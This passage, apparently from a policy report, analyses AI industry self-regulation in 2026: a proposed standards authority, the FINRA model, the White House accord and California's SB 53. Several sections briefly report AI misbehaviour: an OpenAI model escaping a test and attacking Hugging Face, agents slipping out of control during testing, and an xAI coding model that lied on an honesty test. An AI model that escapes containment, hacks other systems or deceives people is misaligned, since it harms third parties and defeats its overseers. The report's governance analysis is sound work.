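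Within a day of publication, the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all endorsed the proposal in some form. Elon Musk of xAI, which does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, called it a good starting point for discussions. The endorsements did not commit the companies to anything, including submitting a model.

### Amodei's preference for a federal agency

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in a June essay for a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models. He based the idea on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before airlines can fly them. Axios concluded that Amodei and Hassabis agreed that the federal government should regulate them and differed mainly over who should hold the authority.

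The two designs would differ most in their early years. An agency with the powers Amodei proposed could stop a release from the day it opened, whereas Hassabis's body would start without that power. The companies the agency regulated also couldn't end its funding by leaving. But creating the agency would require an act of Congress, while Hassabis hoped to have his body running within months. An industry-funded body might also find it easier to pay for scarce experts.

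If the mandatory stage ever began, the designs would be more alike, because only a government can make passing a test a legal condition of sale. They would then differ only in who writes the test and who employs the examiners.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, was skeptical of the voluntary approach. TechCentral quoted him as saying, "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." This is a good objection to the first stage of Hassabis's plan, but it applies much less to the second, which is why losing the government's backing mattered so much.

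### How the plan lost its government partner

Federal backing looked possible for a few weeks in the summer. The Trump administration circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization for companies that produce state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The order had stalled by late August.

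In early September, officials were still considering two options, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026), and neither resembled Amodei's agency. One was an industry-funded body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokers. The other was a voluntary ratings scheme like the Motion Picture Association's for films.

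Accounts of why the order stalled differ in emphasis. Stan wrote that it had failed to win enough support inside the administration. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, 李 blamed public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The two explanations are compatible. Constantin, citing Politico, noted that Zuckerberg had raised concerns about a national regulator in a call with Donald Trump in the week of 17 August. The order had stalled by the end of the following week. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that the call caused the order to stall.

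The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to find consensus in the industry before the government got involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. If that consensus had to include Meta, the condition worked much like a unanimity rule, because Meta could keep the government out by continuing to say no.

The three companies responded by going ahead without Meta. Their talks had begun before Amodei publicly called for slower development on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call the same day and linked it to his own proposal. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two companies on a body derived from that proposal, The Straits Times reported. A smaller group can agree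 more easily, but it covers less of the industry, and the companies outside it have had no part in writing the rules.

The founders may see the industry body as a stopgap. Asianet Newsable reported that some of their representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has also called on the US government to establish formal safety standards and a regulatory body.

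### What the authority would do

The authority would reportedly have four tasks:

- It would support outside organizations that test models before release.
- It would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents.
- It would define what the voluntary commitments that AI companies have already made require in practice.
- It would set the qualifications for independent auditors of models and developers.

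Most of these tasks involve agreeing on a common standard, which a committee with no power can often do. None directly requires a company to hold back a model. The reported tasks do not include coordinating a slowdown, which Hassabis suggested the body could do.

Defining existing pledges could be the most useful of the four. A company that has promised early warning of serious incidents could keep that promise by phoning a government office within a day or by publishing a report three months later. If the authority specified who must hear about an incident and how soon, outsiders could tell whether the company had broken its promise. But the companies that made the vague promises would also be defining them, and each has a reason to prefer a definition that matches what it already does.

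The authority's work on auditors may come too late to guide companies' first choice of auditor. Signatories of the White House accord are due to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported. The authority may not exist by then, and it could be awkward for it to declare auditors unqualified after companies have hired them. Even if the authority sets good qualifications, a developer could still hire the most lenient auditor who meets them. The authority could prevent this by assigning auditors itself, but nothing in the reported plan suggests that it would.

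The founders had also started considering candidates for chief executive, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Joe Biden. The working group also considered the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg for chair. ETV Bharat wrote that the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 cautioned that the companies had not contacted some of the candidates.

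Judging by the list, the founders seem to want people whom both parties in Washington will listen to. The list is less reassuring about independence, because Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and also advises the government's AI testing center. He may well be an excellent choice on technical grounds, but an authority that certifies auditors of OpenAI would need a clear rule about such ties.

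Some people doubt that the industry needs another body. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new institution without solving the underlying problem. The Forum already does some of the same work, so the authority would have to do something that the Forum doesn't. It could do this by setting rules for auditors and spelling out what pledges mean, if members had to follow them.

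### What the founders have not settled

In September, the working group was still debating whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members of the group think CAISI has too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want the authority to run additional evaluations.

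An authority that ran its own tests would not have to rely on what a company chose to report. It would also know immediately when a member had failed to send it a model, which could cut the detection lag for that practice to almost nothing, provided it told the other members. But testing is expensive, and a company might hesitate to give an unreleased model to an organization that its two main rivals help pay for. An authority that only wrote standards for outside testers would be cheaper and hold fewer secrets, but it would also know less.

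Membership is also unsettled. The planners don't expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, 李 reported, though a model that became capable enough could later come under the authority's standards. It is unclear how those standards would apply to a company that never joined. Hassabis suggested in July that prestige would draw labs in, since having models that needed testing would show that a lab mattered. That might attract an ambitious newcomer, but Meta probably doesn't need the recognition.

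The plan's coverage of Chinese developers is a bigger gap. Hassabis wanted the same test for every frontier model, whatever its country of origin, but TechCentral noted that he had not explained how an American body would make companies such as DeepSeek or Zhipu take part. Even a mandatory US test would only control access to the US market. Developers anywhere can publish a model's weights, and no authority can recall them.

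It is also unclear what happens to a member that fails. Stan wrote in late September that the companies had not set out the authority's enforcement powers. It could publish a bad result, withhold a certificate, expel the member, or do nothing. If it cannot fine or expel members, it will be an advisory coordination body regardless of its name.

### How the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority gets its power

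FINRA is also a private organization funded by its members, which is probably why AI companies like the comparison. But FINRA's power comes from federal law.

The Maloney Act of 1938 amended the Securities Exchange Act to let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered the following year. In 2007 it combined with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

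Membership was voluntary at first, but the law let the association bar its members from giving outside brokers better terms than they gave the general public, so brokers who stayed out lost the discounts that dealers gave each other. Congress made membership compulsory for most brokers in 1983. A broker that deals with the public now generally has to belong to FINRA to stay in business.

FINRA writes detailed rules for its members and can demand documents and testimony from them. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or bar an individual from working for any member. A firm or individual that loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

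The SEC supervises FINRA in turn. It must approve most new FINRA rules, and it can change existing ones, overturn penalties, or revoke FINRA's registration. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court thought the Constitution probably does not let a private body exercise that much power unsupervised.

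The AI authority would lack most of this, at least in the form that the companies were planning in September.

| Feature | FINRA | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Registration with the SEC under federal law | No statute; an arrangement among companies |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Rules undecided; no law makes anyone join |
| Approval of rules | The SEC approves most changes | No government approval |
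| Access to information | Members must produce documents and testify | Not specified |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion and bars on individuals | Not specified |
| Appeals | To the SEC and then a federal court | Not specified |
| Supervision | The SEC can overrule or deregister it | No government oversight |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Hassabis proposed an independent majority; no confirmed design |

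The companies could fill some of these gaps by contract. Members could agree to open their records to the authority, accept fines, send disputes to an arbitrator and give independent board members a majority. But the companies can't make membership compulsory themselves, and FINRA's other powers depend heavily on compulsory membership. In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), another federal appeals court held that FINRA could not sue to collect its fines. Firms still have a strong reason to pay, because a firm that refuses can lose its membership, and with it the right to do business.

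In the release game from the opening section, a firm whose rival delays gains 2 by releasing its model instead of delaying too. Suppose an authority has probability q of catching a firm that breaks an agreed delay, and imposes a penalty worth s when it does. The firm expects to lose qs by breaking the agreement, so it will prefer to delay only if qs is greater than 2. If the authority catches every breach, s must be more than 2. If it catches one breach in four, s must be more than 8, which exceeds the 5 that the firm earned from the release.

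A member of a voluntary body can leave instead of paying a fine, so the most it can lose is v, the value of being a member, however large the fine. For a broker, v is roughly the value of the whole business. For an AI developer, v might consist of a better reputation, some influence over the standards, and useful information from the other members. These benefits may be enough to make a company hand over a model for review, since the others will quickly notice if it doesn't, but they are unlikely to outweigh winning a large market by releasing first.

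Outside backing could raise v a great deal. If insurers covered only members, or government departments bought only models that the authority had reviewed, expulsion would hurt a developer's business, and the authority would have some of FINRA's power without a new statute. But if the three founders tried to create the same pressure themselves by agreeing to treat outsiders worse, as the old brokers' association did, they could expect an antitrust complaint.

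### Meta's opposition and the Open Secure AI Alliance

Meta has been the most prominent developer to oppose the plan. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). On 15 September, he also publicly argued for each company acting alone.

Thomas (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* that Zuckerberg argued developers already have enough reason to be careful. In his view, customers want models they can trust, so a lab that neglects alignment (making a model reliably do what people intend) will fall behind, and a lab whose model causes harm faces significant liability. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent earlier in the year to improve its security. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he said. He added that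 Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas and that other labs could do the same.

In effect, the argument is that customers and courts already punish rushed releases enough to change the payoffs of the release game. The Muse delay is evidence that companies sometimes wait without anyone organizing it. The argument is fairly convincing for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that leaks their data.

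It is weaker for harms that fall on strangers or arrive long after the release. A company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes. Legal penalties can be large, but they can also be slow. A few weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle US state lawsuits alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement came many years after both products had launched.

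Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and has signed the White House accord, both of which leave each company to carry out safety measures for itself. Meta seems to object to a body that could tell it what to do, so softening the wording of particular standards might not persuade it to join.

Huang has similarly argued that safety is an engineering problem for companies to solve and that regulation could slow innovation. On 27 July, less than two weeks after Hassabis published his proposal, Nvidia launched its own group, the Open Secure AI Alliance. The founding partners included IBM, Cisco, Cloudflare, Salesforce, the model repository Hugging Face and the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), which does not list Meta.

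The alliance builds and shares open AI tools for people who defend computer systems. An attack on Hugging Face shows why they might want such tools. Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with closed models from leading developers, but the models' safeguards blocked it. It responded using GLM 5.2 instead, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI then revealed that one of its models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test.

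The incident supports both sides. The model's escape is a good reason for stricter testing before release, and probably during development too. But the defenders needed a model that no outside company could restrict, and rules that discouraged open models could have left them without one.

The alliance grew quickly to more than 120 members and had proposed its own guidelines, known as SAFE, by early August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Few of its named founders train frontier models and its main purpose is to share security tools, so it isn't a direct substitute for the planned authority. It could still compete with the authority over standards. A developer of open models that dislikes the authority's rules can now turn to the alliance instead, and the two groups will find it harder to agree on one set of guidelines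 once each has invested in its own.

### Whether the founders would write rules against their rivals

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails. According to The Straits Times, he said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

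The founders could harm competitors without meaning to. If preparing a model for review cost $5 million, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion a year and 10% for one with $50 million. Rules that apply after release could be worse for open-weight developers. A company that runs its model on its own servers can fix a vulnerability for every user at once, but a developer that has published its weights can't make anyone install a corrected version. A rule requiring developers to fix every copy quickly would therefore in effect ban open weights.

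The founders do not seem to have answered Gomez point by point, but Hassabis's July essay had already addressed some of these worries. His proposal exempted models below the frontier, including those from startups and universities. It treated open and closed models alike, offered frontier status to any organization whose model met the benchmarks, and gave open-source representatives seats on the board.

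The exemption suits most small companies, but it would help a company like Cohere less if that company neared the frontier, because the costs would arrive just as it became a serious competitor. Treating open and closed models alike is also not entirely neutral, because their developers can respond to flaws in very different ways. Board seats might help with both problems, but Hassabis proposed them as part of a body under federal oversight, and the three companies have not confirmed that the new authority would include them.

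As long as the authority's rules are voluntary, it can't do much to exclude anyone. The risk of exclusion grows if customers, insurers or governments start to require its approval, but that requirement would also make its rules effective. Brokers have some legal protection against exclusion. The Securities Exchange Act forbids FINRA's rules from burdening competition more than the law's purposes require, and the SEC checks for this when it reviews a new rule. By going ahead without the government, the three companies gave up a source of power over the authority's members, and their rivals have no equivalent agency to review its rules for harm to competition.

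## Voluntary pledges and the White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after OpenAI confirmed it was planning a standards authority with Google and Anthropic, the three companies signed a much looser agreement at the White House. Nvidia, Elon Musk's xAI and Meta also signed, although Meta had opposed the authority.

The accord is one of several pledges that AI companies have made since 2023 without setting up a standing body to carry them out. These pledges offer a rough comparison for the Frontier Model Forum. If companies keep such pledges about as well as they follow an advisory body's advice, the body adds little.

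### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming), to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their models could do. *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House text of the commitments, limited the promises about particular models to models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

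Eight more companies signed that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere. Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The commitments outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, which the next administration rescinded.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to adopt safety frameworks and follow them. The pledge had wider coverage than the Forum ever has, since the signatories included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China.

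Most of the leading developers published a framework, which outsiders can easily check. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counts twelve that published one after the summit. Some were slow. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that xAI issued a draft consisting largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version that August, six months after its own deadline. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of the companies.

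Sticking to a framework is harder to enforce. The August version of xAI's framework barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company said the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. It may have been right, but the Seoul pledge had not given anyone the job of deciding.

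### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

The best evidence on the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025), which scores all 16 signatories. The commitments include no test of whether a company has kept them, so the paper first divides the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has a program to detect insider threats.

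Two of the researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 75.6% of the 480 cases and settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording in the commitments and uneven documentation were major causes of disagreement.

A company got a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. The scores therefore measure disclosure, which is an imperfect guide to conduct. A company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it gets no point for doing so. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence.

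The average score was 53.3%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. The first group's two-month head start is unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff.

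| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labeling AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which the text lists among 11 companies with a score of zero but which has full marks in the results table. Weight security has the lowest average of the commitments with either figure. Disclosure is also a weaker guide to conduct here than for the other commitments, because a company that describes its defenses in detail may help a thief. Still, at least one company met each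 of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

The 92% figure for labeling is too high because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 83.9%.

Companies did well on commitments where publicity also helps them sell their products. All 16 reported what their models can do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every kind of risk in the commitment, and only those two shared non-public information with the government. Companies also interpreted the promises generously. Meta, for example, claimed that publishing material about its models met the commitment on sharing information, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting.

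The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. This is encouraging for the Forum, but its members may have scored higher for other reasons. The Forum admits only companies that already publish safety guidelines. Membership also helped companies earn at least one of the 30 points directly, because it counted as evidence that they shared information about risks. That point is worth only about 3 percentage points of a gap of nearly 34, so the admission requirement is probably the more serious problem.

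All six Forum members were among the first seven signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, which hints that signing early did little by itself, though one company isn't enough to establish that. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show how much the pledge or the Forum changed companies' behavior.

### What the companies signed in September 2026

The accord's full name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Donald Trump signed it alongside the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and xAI's founder Elon Musk. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Forum, did not sign, nor did any Chinese developers.

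The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the accord's text. The accord starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is close to what Zuckerberg had argued two weeks earlier. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits. CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on the first dates.

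| Layer | What the company commits to | First dates |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
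| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had none. In January a journalist will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, and refusing to answer would be embarrassing. But the commitment on the board committee is only to "aim" to meet, and the minimum standards are internal, so each of the six companies could adopt a different minimum.

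The accord also doesn't require the auditor to judge whether a company's controls are sufficient. If a company's control is to scan 1% of its model's activity for signs of hacking, an auditor who confirms that the scanner covers 1% has found that the control operates as intended, even if 1% is too little. A good auditor might raise the point anyway, but would risk losing the client.

The companies mostly check their own compliance. The internal team, the auditor and the board committee all work for the company or its shareholders, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government. According to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Trump said that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. The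 Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that in early November the administration still hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies. The December meeting suggests that the task force has taken on at least part of the monitoring.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that the administration had announced no way to enforce it. A company that misses a deadline faces bad publicity and perhaps private criticism.

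None of the accord's four layers sets a capability threshold at which a company must stop training or hold back a release, though companies must fix the problems they find. Some signatories were already doing part of what the accord requires, according to NEPM. Amodei, who had called for slower development earlier in the month, said after the meeting that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion".

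The companies agreed to meet regularly and develop new safety standards and best practices as models improve. This clause could eventually matter more than the four layers. If the companies follow through, the accord will have created its own advisory coordination body, with Meta and xAI as members. It isn't clear when the companies would meet, who would chair the meetings, or how their standards would fit with those of the Forum and the planned authority.

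### What a convening government adds

A government can convene people who would not meet at one another's invitation. The Forum's board consists mostly of policy staff, while company leaders signed the accord themselves. Those leaders can order a delay or give the safety team more money without persuading anyone above them. Their attention may not last, though, and others will do the work after the signing ceremony.

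A government can also set a date for an awkward decision, which rivals can put off indefinitely if each is content to wait for the others. The signatories went two months without public deadlines, then got a full set after one meeting with the task force.

Officials may also get to see the models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that new agreements let CAISI, the government's testing center, evaluate models before and after release. Companies that hesitate to show an unreleased model to a committee of competitors may accept testing by a government laboratory, since it doesn't compete with them. Officials could learn from even one independent test that a company's account of its model was wrong.

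That center is weak, however. The Associated Press reported in November that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had recently asked it to report informally to a White House office, which worried critics who wanted its findings to be independent of politics. Supporters of the change thought it might bring the center more prominence and money.

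Finally, companies know that a government can compel them to act. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If the signatories believe that breaking a pledge will bring a stricter law, they have a reason to keep their pledges even without a penalty in the text. In the release game, the prospect of such a law lowers the payoff from releasing early. The threat was not very convincing in September 2026, because Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked, as Duball pointed out. But the June order against Fable 5 had shown companies that officials could act without a new law.

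A government's interest also changes with its politics. The Biden administration called the companies' voluntary commitments a critical step but set up no system to check whether the companies kept them. A standing committee of member companies might have continued work on the commitments through a change of president.

### How California made safety frameworks a legal duty

California wrote into law the main promise from Seoul, that developers would publish safety frameworks and follow them. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its findings, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), state that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice". But not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient, so the legislature made publication compulsory.

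The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out whom the law covers. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large one also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large frontier developer must do the following:

- It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year.
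- It must publish a report on each new frontier model before deploying it, including the results of safety assessments.
- It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury.
- It must send the same office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, normally every three months.

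A developer must also follow its framework. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but private citizens can't sue over violations. The law also protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks.

The developer largely decides what the framework contains. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise and a detailed rule could soon be out of date, so the law lets companies design their own safeguards and gives the state evidence to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

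SB 53 is therefore an example of outside backing for a practice that began voluntarily. Companies had tried out frameworks before the law required them, so legislators could see that the requirement was workable. A pledge can be useful in this way even if some signatories neglect it.

### Evidence on compliance with SB 53

Legal requirements seem to have led companies to publish fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had done so as American and European deadlines approached. The institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, also judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

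Making a pledge binding gives a company a good reason to promise less, since it can be fined for breaking its promises. Anthropic's response to SB 53 shows this drawback. The company already had a detailed voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if a model became dangerous before adequate safeguards were ready. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Gallagher argues that this document is much thinner and ties no binding safeguards to its risk levels.

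In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from its voluntary policy. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". He was more or less describing a prisoner's dilemma. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he didn't think the company had given in to that pressure.

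SB 53 would probably not have prevented the change even if the original policy had been the legally binding document. The law allows a developer to weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains why.

Readers may not learn much from a developer's explanation of a revision. Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks and compared every material change with the company's own account of the revision. For 64% of the changes, the account did not specify which commitment had changed and in what direction. If a general mention counts as disclosure, the figure falls to 30%. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less likely to announce these clearly than changes that strengthened one.

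The figures cover revisions from both before and after the law, so they don't measure violations. They also depend on judgment, because an AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently, though repeated runs gave similar results. SB 53 requires a company to justify a revision but not to list what it changed, and Zhu argues that a list would be more useful. Disclosing the changes takes little work. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its policy, it published a marked-up copy that showed all five material changes.

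The first public allegation of a violation came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose cybersecurity risk it had rated as high. The Midas Project claimed that under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It also had no definitive test for that ability and relied on substitutes.

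OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty seems to have followed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already warned that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. Violations of a loosely written framework are therefore harder to prove, which gives developers another reason to be vague.

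The fine is also small for companies of this size. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at close to $20 billion a year in early 2026, and at that rate the company takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. An investigation might worry executives more, because it can expose internal records.

On 29 September, the day OpenAI signed the White House accord, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with a subpoena over the attack on Hugging Face, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in November, alleging in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company had misled and endangered the public by testing models without adequate safeguards.

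The suit's two claims rely on older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported that the state wants injunctions, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 for each violation. The complaint states that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

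The case may change testing practices more than SB 53 has so far, but it won't directly settle when a developer has broken its own framework.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched in December, have no comparable process behind them. They grew out of a meeting the King held in Scotland in September and confidential discussions that the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, organized afterwards. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories.

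The ten Dumfries House Principles include prudence at the frontier, human accountability, and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), they are meant to describe human values and limits against which people can judge their choices. The announcement mentions no auditor, deadline or progress report. John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said it was up to engineers to put them into practice.

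A statement of values can still be useful, because an employee who objects to a rushed launch can point out that the company endorsed prudence at the frontier. But if a colleague who wants to launch replies that the company is being prudent, the principles don't provide a way to settle the argument.

### A workable start or a substitute for law

Supporters of the White House accord see it as something to build on. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start" and that the companies would do more. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord a positive step towards self-regulation in many ways, but said it left questions open. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including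 in safety.

There is a reasonable case for starting this way. Nobody yet knows the best method of auditing a frontier developer, and six companies that each hire an auditor will learn something about it. They can correct a mistake in weeks, while a legislature might take years. A voluntary practice can also become law fairly quickly, as safety frameworks did when California passed SB 53 less than a year and a half after the Seoul summit.

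Critics doubt that companies will police themselves well when safety conflicts with speed. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. In Pascal's view, the public bears the consequences of decisions that companies make under competitive pressure.

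The companies' record on restraint favors the critics. Anthropic had a written commitment to pause for over two years but dropped it when rivals would not match it, and the accord does nothing to make them do so. The supporters' case is stronger for audits and internal controls, which cost much less than pausing and can be adopted without falling behind rivals.

Whether the accord becomes a substitute for law depends mostly on what happens to existing laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress did that, California could no longer hold American developers accountable for breaking their frameworks, and under the accord only their own auditors and boards would hold them to their promises.

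## The call to slow development and the antitrust limits on agreement

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Their employers' pledges had not included such restraint. The letter also described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included senior staff at several labs, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

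The letter committed no company to anything, and few of its signatories could have made such a promise for their employers. Anthropic had gone a little further in June, when its research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The institute thought that stopping unilaterally would mainly change which company was in front.

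### Amodei's essay and its endorsements

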